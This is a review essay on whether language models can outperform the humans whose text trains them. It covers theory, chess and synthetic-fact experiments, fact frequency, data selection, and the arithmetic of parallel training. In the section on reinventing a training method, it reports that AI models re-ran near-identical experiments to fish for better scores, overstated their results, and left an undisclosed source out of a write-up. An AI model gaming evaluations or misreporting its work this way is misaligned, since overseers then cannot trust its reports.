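Models do better than the public on some well-known misconceptions, as *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found. If models just repeated what most people believe, they would accept these myths as often as people do. One likely reason they don't is that people who believe a myth about the brain rarely write about it at length, whereas psychologists write whole books to debunk such myths. Later training may also have corrected some of the errors.

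A model's preference for a true answer over a false one is weak evidence that it can distinguish them. Suppose half of the training answers to a question are right and the rest are split evenly among N different wrong answers. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that a model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N. If N is at least 2, the model will prefer the right answer to any single wrong one. To rule this out, experiments on shared errors have to make one false answer as common as the true one.

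### Drawing on whoever knows the subject

Cancelling errors is one of three routes to transcendence that Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, set out:

- **Cancelling independent errors** ("skill denoising") works when all the sources answer the same questions and make different mistakes.
- **Drawing on whoever knows the subject** ("skill selection") works when sources know different things and write mostly about what they know.
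- **Combining facts that no one person held** ("skill generalization") works when a question is new to every source but the model can work out the answer from what several of them wrote.

Drawing on specialists doesn't require a low temperature. Proposition 1 ruled out transcendence at a temperature of 1 only because it assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In reality, a lawyer is likelier than a chemist to write about contracts. Abreu and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 gives a condition that must hold for a model that samples in proportion to beat both of two experts, a and b:

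E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here rₓ(a) is the expected reward of expert a on question x, g(a|x) is the probability that an answer to x in the training data came from a, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, the expert who writes more on a question must, on average, answer it better.

Suppose a chemist and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each scores 60% on a test divided equally between the two. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that samples answers in proportion to each person's share of the text scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, in both fields, and beats both of them overall. If each writes half the text in each field, the model scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text in the other's field, it scores 36%.

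The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the chemist were better than the lawyer at everything and also wrote more about everything, the inequality would hold, but mixing in the lawyer's answers could only lower the model's score below the chemist's. The proof derives the theorem by adding together two separate requirements, that the mixture beats a and that it beats b.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that language models work well only because people tend to write about what they know. This tendency varies by subject. A model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about the traits of Virgos in October 2023, it listed them as fact. On conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where the most talkative people may be the least accurate, a model that imitates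 what people write could do worse than the average person. Cunningham also suspects that later training on answers written by paid non-experts has a drawback, because it shifts the model away from imitating specialists and towards imitating the non-experts.

Most academic and technical subjects probably meet the condition fairly well, since few people without training write textbooks or answer questions on engineering forums.

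### Better across many subjects or better in one

The chemist-and-lawyer model scored 84% in chemistry, below the chemist's 90%. It beat the chemist overall only because the test also included law. At a low temperature, it would choose the most likely answer more often, but it would still repeat any mistakes the chemist makes consistently.

Transcendence depends on an average over test questions, so it is easier to achieve on a broad test. On the 57-subject exam of Hendrycks and colleagues, a specialist who got 90% in one subject and matched the crowd workers' 34.5% in the other 56 would average about 35.5%. GPT-3, with 43.9%, would have beaten every such specialist overall, although each would have scored about twice as high as GPT-3 in their own subject. Real specialists would do better than the crowd workers in neighbouring subjects, but not by enough to change this general result.

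Cunningham distinguishes four levels of "superhuman" performance. An AI can make smaller errors than people do on average, than the crowd's averaged answer, than the best single person, or than whoever is best on each question. Transcendence corresponds to beating the best single person. A model can do this across many subjects by drawing on specialists, but that isn't enough to beat the best person on each question.

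Within one subject, a model can outperform even the best source by cancelling out errors, if that source makes random ones. But Zhang and colleagues warn that this isn't evidence that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't. In all their examples, the experts already gave the right answer some of the time.

### Combining what different people know

A model might answer a question that none of its sources could by combining their knowledge. One of Cunningham's examples can be adapted to a wheat field. Two farmers know that the field yields 8 tonnes with both water and fertiliser. One also knows that it yields 4 tonnes with fertiliser alone, and the other knows that it yields 6 tonnes with water alone. Neither has seen what it yields with no water or fertiliser. A model that has learned from both farmers can work out that going without water reduces the yield by 4 tonnes and going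 without fertiliser reduces it by 2, and predict a yield of 2 tonnes without either.

The prediction assumes that the effects add up. If fertiliser does nothing in dry soil, the true yield is 4 tonnes and the model is wrong. To combine knowledge correctly this way, the model must have learned how the effects combine as well as the individual facts.

Abreu and colleagues explain how a model could learn such a structure, using questions with two steps. One person knows who wrote a film and another knows which prize that screenwriter won, and the question is which prize the film's screenwriter won. A model could memorise the answer to every two-step question in its training data, or it could store the single facts and look up two in a row. If it saw 5,000 two-step answers built from 1,000 single facts, memorising would take 5,000 entries, while looking facts up would take 1,000 plus a fixed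 cost for combining them. In general, combining is the simpler solution once

|D| > |F| + κ

where |D| is the number of two-step training examples, |F| is the number of single facts and κ is the fixed cost. A model that learns the simpler solution can then apply it to facts from different people. The argument assumes that training favours simple solutions, and that single individuals have written enough two-step answers to teach the pattern. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, this route was much less reliable than the other two. It became easier when the model wrote down the intermediate fact, since each step was then a question that at least one source could answer.

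### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a bolder argument in 2023. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had suggested that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever disagreed, saying that to predict text really well, a model has to understand the reality that produced it, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas that make people act as they do. One could then ask the model what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Even if no such person exists, the model could use its understanding of how people's characteristics affect their behaviour to extrapolate to someone more able than anyone in the data. Sutskever thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

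Patel asked where the model would get such insight, and Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people. This is plausible up to the level of the best people in the data. A request for an expert's answer can steer a model towards text by experts. Beyond that level, the training objective does not directly help. It rewards a model for predicting what real people wrote, and no text by the imaginary person exists to check the extrapolation against, so a model could just as well learn to imitate how wise people sound.

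Extrapolation has some support in a simpler setting. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, a system trained on records of behaviour and the score each attempt achieved. Users who ask it for a high score can get better performance than the best recorded attempt. But web text rarely comes with a score, so a language model would have to infer from the text which writers were more capable.

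Text contains observations as well as opinions, and an observation can hold more information than its author noticed. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded planetary positions but never found the pattern in them. Johannes Kepler later used those records to discover that planets move in ellipses. A model trained to predict Brahe's next entry would do better if it learned the ellipses, even though no astronomer of Brahe's time could have told it about them.

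Getting such knowledge out of an imitator might depend on how the request is worded. Cunningham suggests that a model trained on old astronomy could answer the question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" with the same mistakes an astronomer of the period would make. If the prompt were instead the start of an observation record for that date, the model might complete it with the planet's true position. Writing in 2023, Cunningham could find no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that no person had solved, but their developers trained them with methods that go well beyond imitation.

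## Experiments that change the training data

In theory, a model can outperform the people it learned from, but the theorems assume unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern. Experiments can test the idea under more realistic conditions by changing the training data and measuring how the model's ability changes. The best-controlled experiments use small models and invented facts, because repeatedly training a frontier model on different text would be too expensive.

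### Chess games by weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. They started from about a billion games played on Lichess, a free chess website, and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model had 50 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The training data contained only the moves, written as text, and the result of each game, without the rules or any picture of the board. A model lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

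Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. This put the model capped at 1000 nearly 500 points above the best player in its data, and a player with that lead should take more than 90% of the points in a match. The models beat the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted.

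Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate 100 games by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40%, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits how weak players tend to lose, playing sensibly until they make one terrible move. If different players blunder in different ways, the most popular move is usually a sensible one.

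The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data lacked diversity. In a sample of a million games, they measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. The choices varied most among players rated up to 1000, less with the cap at 1300, and least with the cap at 1500. On this account, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Players at 1500 presumably share gaps in their understanding, so a majority vote among them can't correct the resulting mistakes.

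This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. There were only three datasets, and the players' skill and the variety of their moves changed together. None of the models got much beyond 1500, but that could also be because a model of this size can't do much better without seeing the board. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

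### Simulated experts

Abreu and colleagues could control diversity directly because they invented their experts. They took a network of facts with the structure of Wikidata, the database behind much of Wikipedia, and replaced the real names with fictional ones, so GPT-2, the 2019 language model they used for most of the experiments, couldn't have learned any of the facts beforehand. They gave each simulated expert some of the true facts and a plausible falsehood in place of each of the others, such as the wrong country for someone's birthplace. They then trained the model on paragraphs of simple sentences stating the experts' beliefs.

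With 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. The experts' errors were scattered over many different wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common one.

The results for specialists were even better. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and had each expert know only 1% or 10% of all the facts, concentrated in particular subjects. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy also improved as experts kept more closely to what they knew, as the theory predicts.

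Combining facts was much harder. Abreu and colleagues asked a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 two-step questions whose two facts came from different experts. The model could recall nearly every individual fact, yet it got only 34% of these questions right. Guessing the answer of the right type that most often goes with the second half of the question would have scored 20%. Rewording the paragraphs in the training data raised accuracy to 37%, and having the model write down the intermediate fact raised it to more than 60%. Two-step examples in the training data also helped, but the training data already included all 80,000 that the experts could supply.

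Broad data can make a model better than any of its sources, at least in a setting this simple. But learning many people's facts did not make the model good at reasoning with them. The setting also makes the task easier because many experts write about each fact in short, plain sentences, whereas on the web some facts appear thousands of times and others only once.

### How often a fact appears

In studies of real text, researchers have mostly measured how often facts appear rather than varying that frequency. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mentioned the person or thing the question was about. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that larger models did better on rare facts, and that each doubling in size added about the same amount of accuracy.

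*NanoKnow* (2026) found much the same pattern in nanochat, a small model whose training text is public. The study sorted quiz questions by how many training documents contained the answer. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for those found in one to five. But accuracy also tended to rise with frequency when the model was given a passage containing the answer and didn't have to remember it. Part of the pattern must therefore have another cause. Questions about well-known things may be easier, or the model may read better when the subject is familiar.

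*LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts as models learned and forgot them during pretraining. Its results suggest that whether a model learns a fact depends on when the fact appears in training and how the text refers to its subject, as well as how often it appears.

The most detailed measurements come from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated system then checked whether each reference existed and had the right title, authors and other details. For 16 models of a standard design, the quality of the references roughly followed this formula:

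quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. These coefficients imply that ten times as much literature on a topic improves recall about as much as doubling the model's size. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and size accounted for more than two-thirds of that.

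The smallest Llama model had too little information about political science, and eight of the nine references it gave were the same 1971 book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different dates. Larger models could recall more obscure work. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion weights and 806 for the version with 405 billion.

Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study, scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, a topic with 32 scholarly works, compared with 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the formula.

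The tiny topic was also a harder test. Naming ten of its 32 works means recalling nearly a third of the literature, while a model asked about climate change can pick the ten most famous of more than a million works. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek's scores had almost no correlation with the size of the literature, so its poor result on one tiny topic may be weak evidence about rare topics in general.

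Most adults couldn't name a paper on preventing rural school dropout, so a score of 0.43 is still far above what the average person would get. People do better than models on things hardly anyone has written about, such as who lives next door or when the village shop shuts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews work on such gaps and concludes that models have kept failing on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent facts as they have grown.

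### How much a weight can hold

A model's size limits how many facts it can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, cited by Smith and colleagues, put the capacity at roughly two bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights could hold about two trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. A century has some 36,500 days, so a date of birth takes about 15 bits, and the model could in principle store about 130 billion of these dates.

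This is far more knowledge than any one person can recite, but it is small compared with the training text. One public collection of web text contains 24 trillion tokens, which leaves the model about a twelfth of a bit of storage per token. It can memorise only a small part of the text and has to rely on patterns that recur across documents. This may be one reason models learn common facts but often miss rare ones.

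Storing facts separately might free up room in a model for other things. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) moved rarer knowledge out of a small language model and into large banks of additional weights, which the model draws on as needed. Not counting the memory banks, these small models had half as many weights as ordinary models that performed equally well. This suggests that a good part of an ordinary model's size is used to store facts it rarely uses.

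### Matching the text to the test

The experiments most relevant to current models change the pretraining text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to the practice questions of chosen tests and keeps the top 10%. The researchers trained more than 500 models to compare this with other ways of choosing text. To reach the same average score on ten standard tests, models trained on the matched text needed about a fifth as much computing power as models trained on unfiltered text, and 35% to 55% as much as models trained on text chosen by the best existing filters.

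The researchers also matched the text to one test at a time. The table shows some results for models with 7 billion weights, each trained on 140 billion tokens.

| Text chosen to resemble | Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | Everyday physical common sense (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0% | 25.3% | 74.1% |
| TriviaQA | 42.2% | 48.8% | 75.1% |
| PIQA | 27.0% | 17.3% | 82.6% |
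| All ten tests | 48.9% | 40.4% | 81.3% |

The model trained on text resembling PIQA was the best at physical common sense, but on the 57-subject exam it barely beat the 25% expected from guessing. Since all these models had the same size and amount of training, the choice of text must have caused the differences. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between frequency and accuracy. It also shows that a model can do well on everyday common sense but poorly on factual knowledge, and that the two depend on different kinds of text.

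At a larger training budget, the models trained on text chosen to resemble all ten tests did best on those tests but came third on 39 others, scoring 44.2% against 46.4% for models matched to the 39. Text matched to the 39 tests also produced good scores on the original ten. Apart from an initial plateau, scores improved as the researchers added more tests to the target list, and this variety helped even on questions they hadn't targeted.

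These results change what "broad data" has to mean in Hinton's explanation. More miscellaneous text isn't necessarily better, since a well-chosen tenth of it produced a better model with the same amount of computing. Some ways of choosing text were worse than not filtering it. Training on text that resembled the contents of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, gave an average of 52.3% on the ten tests, compared with 56% for unfiltered text. But to outperform the average person at law, medicine, cookery and tax, a model needs text relevant to all of them, so its data must still be broad. Larger models also benefited from keeping more of the web. The best share to keep rose from 3% with a small amount of training computation to an estimated 30% with a thousand times as much.

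### Predicting things that are not in the data

Repetition helps a model recall facts, but it may not be what a model needs to predict new ones. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of examples that appear only once. They started from an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds and 50 of them belong to species seen just once, the chance that the next bird is of a new species is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Similarly, many one-off examples in a training set suggest that much remains unseen. A model whose confidence reflects the data should then make more predictions that go beyond it.

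Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, with 20 billion and 12 billion weights, on records of known materials. They varied the share of examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once, from none to all. They tested the models on the formulas of materials added to the database after both the training records and the models' original training data ended. The more one-off examples the models had seen, the more of these formulas they got right. The same thing happened when the models predicted changes to DNA sequences.

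The word "discovery" overstates this result, because the prompt already named the elements and described the crystal structure with the composition hidden. The model therefore had much less to work out than a chemist looking for a new material. False predictions also increased, which is hard to avoid because a model that guesses beyond its data will sometimes be wrong. If a share γ of its plausible guesses are true, it makes on average γ/(1 − γ) correct predictions for each false one. That is one correct prediction for each false one if half of the guesses are true, and one for every nine false ones if only 10% are.

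Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether one-off examples had helped only because they made the data more varied. They kept the data at 10,000 examples covering 5,000 combinations of elements and varied how many combinations appeared once. Correct predictions still increased with the number of one-off examples. But because both totals were fixed, the number of examples of each remaining combination also rose, from two to six, so the extra repetition of those combinations may have contributed to the improvement.

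Examples from a different field helped far less here than a wide range of examples within the field. Models trained only on DNA did poorly on materials, however many one-off examples they had seen, and adding DNA data to materials data helped slightly at best. Both models had already been pretrained on the whole web, so these results don't rule out a benefit from that pretraining.

### Reinventing a training method

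*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test, set by Epoch AI, of whether models can go beyond their data. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a method for improving a language model after pretraining. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips for its experiments and no internet access.

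GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. On a generous reading it achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower and seems to have come from earlier work that the model already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and they overstated their results in their write-ups.

By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They did better but still fell short of the original method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, but did not mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments.

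The newer models were also stronger in general, which might explain the difference. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Fable 5.1 scores 164 on Epoch's overall index of ability, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that is better at designing experiments and fixing code might have scored higher without having seen the paper. A clean test would compare two versions of one model, trained on the same data except for the paper. There is more direct evidence that the paper helped GPT-6 Astra, because the model searched the code it had been given for the term "SDPO".

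Epoch came closer to a controlled comparison when it gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, because this kept the model the same. Fable 5 still did not match the original result, so knowing about a method is evidently not enough to make it work. A paper in the prompt may not have the same effect as one in the training data, however, since the model can reread the prompt while it works.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises a July 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues avoided the problem of prior knowledge by giving AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents managed all the engineering for two such questions, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

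This evidence covers only one training method and two research questions. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose solutions can't have been in its training data. So a model can find results that nobody has written down. This may be easier in mathematics because a proof can be checked step by step, while an experiment with a training method takes hours and gives a noisy result.

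### Contaminated tests

If a test's questions and answers are in the training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI built a new version covering flaws from June to August 2026, out of concern that models might have learned about the older ones in training.

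Contamination doesn't always make much difference. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, removing documents that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average score only from 62.5% to 62.3%. Choosing text to resemble the practice questions rather than the real ones also made almost no difference. But the filter looks for shared runs of words, so it would miss a paraphrased question. Larger models also memorise more of their training text than smaller ones do, so a result for a model with 7 billion weights may not hold for a frontier model.

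In comparisons with the average person, contamination matters most on older public exams. It can't explain models' lead on tests that weren't in their training data, such as the unpublished games of ARC-AGI-3.

### The supply of human text

Developers can't keep improving models forever by adding more human text, because people write good text at a limited rate. One response is to reuse text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models repeatedly on a fixed collection of a billion tokens and tested how well they predicted unseen text. A model with 1.5 billion weights stopped improving after eight passes when each update used a large batch of text. A smaller batch raised this to 20 passes, and other changes, such as combining the documents differently on each pass, raised it to 32.

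Selecting training text can also make a limited supply more useful. Min cites a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues in which training several times on filtered text worked better than training on a collection ten times larger that included it, with the same amount of compute.

Better prediction of ordinary text may not be all that matters, though. When Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the second stage of their materials training three or five times, models with many one-off examples lost their advantage. Repetition helped the models with few such examples, but those with many did best after a single pass. Training on the same text again is therefore a poor substitute for new text if the aim is to predict things the text doesn't contain.

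It can also be very slow, because the small batches that worked best in Min's experiments require many more updates, one after another. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion weights, trained this way on 10 trillion different tokens, could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result. Large batches are faster because many copies of the model can share the work, but models trained with them on repeated text learned less.

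## What training many copies at once can and cannot add

Hinton is right that each copy of a model benefits from the data that the others process, but how much this explains depends on what we compare the copy with. A copy that pools its updates with a thousand others will learn far more than one trained only on its own share of the text. We can mostly work out with simple arithmetic whether it will also learn more than a single copy trained on all of the text.

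### One step of training, divided among copies

Suppose a developer trains a model on a batch of four documents. For one weight, backpropagation gives changes of +3, −1, +2 and +4 for the four documents, in some tiny unit. A single machine that processes all four documents averages these numbers and changes the weight by +2.

Now suppose two copies take two documents each. The first copy gets an average of +1 and the second an average of +3. They exchange these results, average them, and both change the weight by +2. Whenever all the copies have equal shares, the average of their gradients equals the average gradient over the whole batch.

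The optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights, gets the same input either way, so even a complicated optimiser makes the same change. Adding numbers in a different order can alter the last digits because computers round their sums, but this favours neither arrangement.

A single copy working through the same batches could therefore learn everything that a thousand copies learn by data-parallel training. Pooling can't add anything that isn't in the documents. Reinforcement learning is different because the copies generate data themselves by attempting problems. A building full of chips need not contain many copies, since engineers also split one copy of a large model across many chips.

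*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports a Google experiment that comes close to varying only the number of copies. Researchers trained a model with two billion weights several times, always on 128 billion tokens. One data-parallel run used the same amount of hardware throughout. Another used four times as much for half of the computation, so that more copies could work at once, and took 80% as long. The first model averaged 60.1 on a set of language tests and the second averaged 60.4. Both averaged 46.4 on tests with images.

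### What the saved time makes possible

The speed gained by training many copies at once matters a great deal, because one chip would take far too long to train a large model. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. By that estimate, a model with a trillion weights, all used for every token, would need 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens of text, about as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. At 400 trillion operations a second, one chip would need about 7,000 years, even if the model could fit on it. If 100,000 such chips could divide the work perfectly, they would need 26 days.

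This is the strongest argument for Hinton's second cause. Developers have only months to train a model, so the amount of hardware they can run at once determines how much text they can use, and a model trained on more relevant text learns more. But the copies help here by making it practical to use the data, so a developer with 100,000 chips and very little text would gain almost nothing from the extra copies.

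### How many copies are useful

Adding copies speeds up training only up to a point. Each document's gradient combines a direction that would help with most text and a part peculiar to that document. Averaging over more documents shrinks the peculiar part, but halving it takes four times as many documents. Once this part is small, adding copies barely changes the averaged direction. Further progress then requires another step, which has to wait for the previous one because its direction depends on the updated weights.

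The critical batch size marks the point where these diminishing returns set in. Bergsma and colleagues describe the trade-off with two quantities: D, the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and S, the number of updates it needs. If B is the number of tokens per update, then

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

Here D_min is the smallest amount of text that could be enough, S_min is the smallest possible number of updates, and B_crit is the critical batch size.

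| Batch size | Text needed | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |
| A fifth of critical | 1.2 × minimum | 6 × minimum |
| Critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| Five times critical | 6 × minimum | 1.2 × minimum |
| Ten times critical | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |

At ten times the critical size, the copies have to process 11 times the minimum amount of text, and they still need more than half as many updates as at the critical size. Even infinitely many copies would need S_min updates, one after another.

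If the amount of text is fixed, a very large batch makes the model worse. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-weight model on 12.1 billion tokens, using different batch sizes. They measured its loss, the average penalty for its predictions on text it hadn't seen, so lower is better. The loss was 2.563 with about half a million tokens per update, 2.592 with two million and 2.891 with 16.5 million. The largest batch allowed only about 730 updates, compared with more than 23,000 for the half-million batch.

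Developers reached this limit with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its original training took three days, mostly with 65,000 tokens per update. Other researchers cut this to 76 minutes in 2019 by using about four million tokens per update and a new optimiser. But they got no further speedup from increasing the tokens per update from about 8 million to 17 million. Bergsma and colleagues' rule puts BERT's critical batch size between those two figures, at about 12 million tokens.

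Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during training. They took saved versions of two OLMo models, whose weights and training text are public, and trained each version for another two billion tokens at several batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that raised the loss by no more than 0.01. In both the one-billion-weight and seven-billion-weight models, it started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off near 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The low starting point makes sense because an untrained model can learn the same basic things, such as which words are common, from almost any document.

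An older shortcut estimates the critical batch size as tr(Σ) / |G|², where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the individual gradients and |G| is the length of the average gradient. Merrill and colleagues found that this estimate was several orders of magnitude too low for the OLMo models. They applied their own measurements to train a billion-weight model, starting with 1,024 documents per update and doubling the batch twice during training. This model needed 43% fewer updates than one that kept the small batch, and its final loss was slightly lower. A model that used 4,096 documents from the start needed 75% fewer updates than the small-batch model, but its final loss was very slightly higher than that of either other model.

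Frontier developers train on far more text than this, so estimates for their models depend on extrapolation. Hanlin Zhang, Depen Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that the critical batch size grows as models and training sets grow together. When they varied the two separately, the amount of text turned out to matter much more than the size of the model. For a model with 302 million weights, they fitted the rule

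B = 22.91 × D^0.47

where both B and D are in tokens. For 15 trillion tokens, it gives about 36 million tokens per update, and therefore some 420,000 updates in sequence. This stretches the rule far beyond the model used to fit it. If the critical batch size instead stayed at the 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues measured, the same text would take about 890,000 updates. They could not say whether their levelling-off is compatible with a rule of this kind.

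Bergsma and colleagues trained around 400 models and fitted their own rule, which gives about 118 million tokens for the same amount of text. This is more than three times the earlier figure of 36 million, mostly because the two groups define the critical batch size differently. Bergsma and colleagues define it as the point where training needs twice the minimum text, whereas Hanlin Zhang and colleagues allow only 20% more than the minimum. Under the formula for D, the first definition gives a batch size five times as large as the second. On the stricter definition, Bergsma and colleagues' estimate would be about 24 million tokens, somewhat below the earlier figure. The two groups used different text and training methods, yet their exponents, 0.47 and 0.462, are almost the same. The larger estimate implies that training needs at least about 127,000 updates in sequence, however many copies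 a developer runs.

A batch of 36 million tokens is about 8,700 documents of the length used for OLMo. If each copy took one document, up to 8,700 copies could usefully work together, so Hinton's figure of thousands of agents is about right for training on this scale. Millions of copies would mostly duplicate one another's work. By the same rule, doubling the number of useful copies takes about 4.4 times as much text, so the value of extra copies depends on having more data.

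A copy working alone for 420,000 updates, with one document each, would read about 1.7 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 90 million weights on about that much text, and it reached a loss of 3.167. Their model with 10 billion weights, trained on 200 billion tokens, reached 2.090. On average, the larger model gave the correct next token almost three times as much probability. Some of that difference is due to its size, but a model that large would gain little from its size if it were trained on only 1.7 billion tokens. In this comparison, pooling makes a large difference because it lets a copy learn from text it would not have had time to read.

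### Trillions of bits and how much they carry

Hinton contrasts the trillion or so bits that copies exchange with the roughly 100 bits in a sentence. His figure for the copies isn't exaggerated, since machines often store each weight's gradient in 16 bits, which gives a model with a trillion weights 16 trillion bits to exchange at every update. But a message can contain much less information than the number of bits used to send it.

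All the copies begin a training step with the same weights, and those weights and the text of the batch fully determine the update. The machines could therefore send one another the text instead of gradients, and each could compute the same update by itself. So an update can't contain more new information than its batch does.

The batch contains far less information than the gradients. A program can use a language model to compress text, because tokens the model predicts well need few bits. Charles and colleagues' largest model, with its loss of 2.090, could compress ordinary web text to about 3 bits per token. Frontier models predict better, so they might need about 2.6. At that rate, a batch of 36 million tokens contains about 94 million bits of new information, which would fit in a 12-megabyte file. The 16 trillion bits of gradients are about 170,000 times as many.

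At Hinton's figure of 100 bits per sentence, 94 million bits equal about 940,000 sentences. Speaking them nonstop, at one every five seconds, would take 54 days, compared with about 1,600 years for his trillion bits. Measurements of real speech give a similar result. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second on average. At that rate, 94 million bits would take about 670 hours, or 28 days.

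The speech figure needs a correction, however, because Coupé and colleagues measured information differently. They calculated how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it, while a language model predicts from all the earlier text, so the same words are easier for it to predict. A simpler check is how long the batch would take to read aloud. Its 36 million tokens are about 27 million English words, or 3,000 hours at 150 words a minute. The plausible range is therefore one to four months of talking day and night.

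Copies still have a huge advantage over people by this measure. If training takes three months and includes 420,000 updates, each update takes about 19 seconds. In that time, the copies pool what a speaker would need one to four months to say, so they are between 100,000 and 600,000 times as fast. But their advantage in new information is far smaller than the raw bit count implies.

The extra bits save computation. If the machines exchanged text, each would have to repeat the work the others had already done. By exchanging gradients, they share the results of that work. A human pupil has to do this work alone, so Hinton is right that copies have something people lack, but it mostly saves computation.

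The model also keeps only part of each batch. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a model of this size can store two trillion bits. Over 420,000 updates, that averages fewer than five million bits per update, or about a twentieth of the information in each batch.

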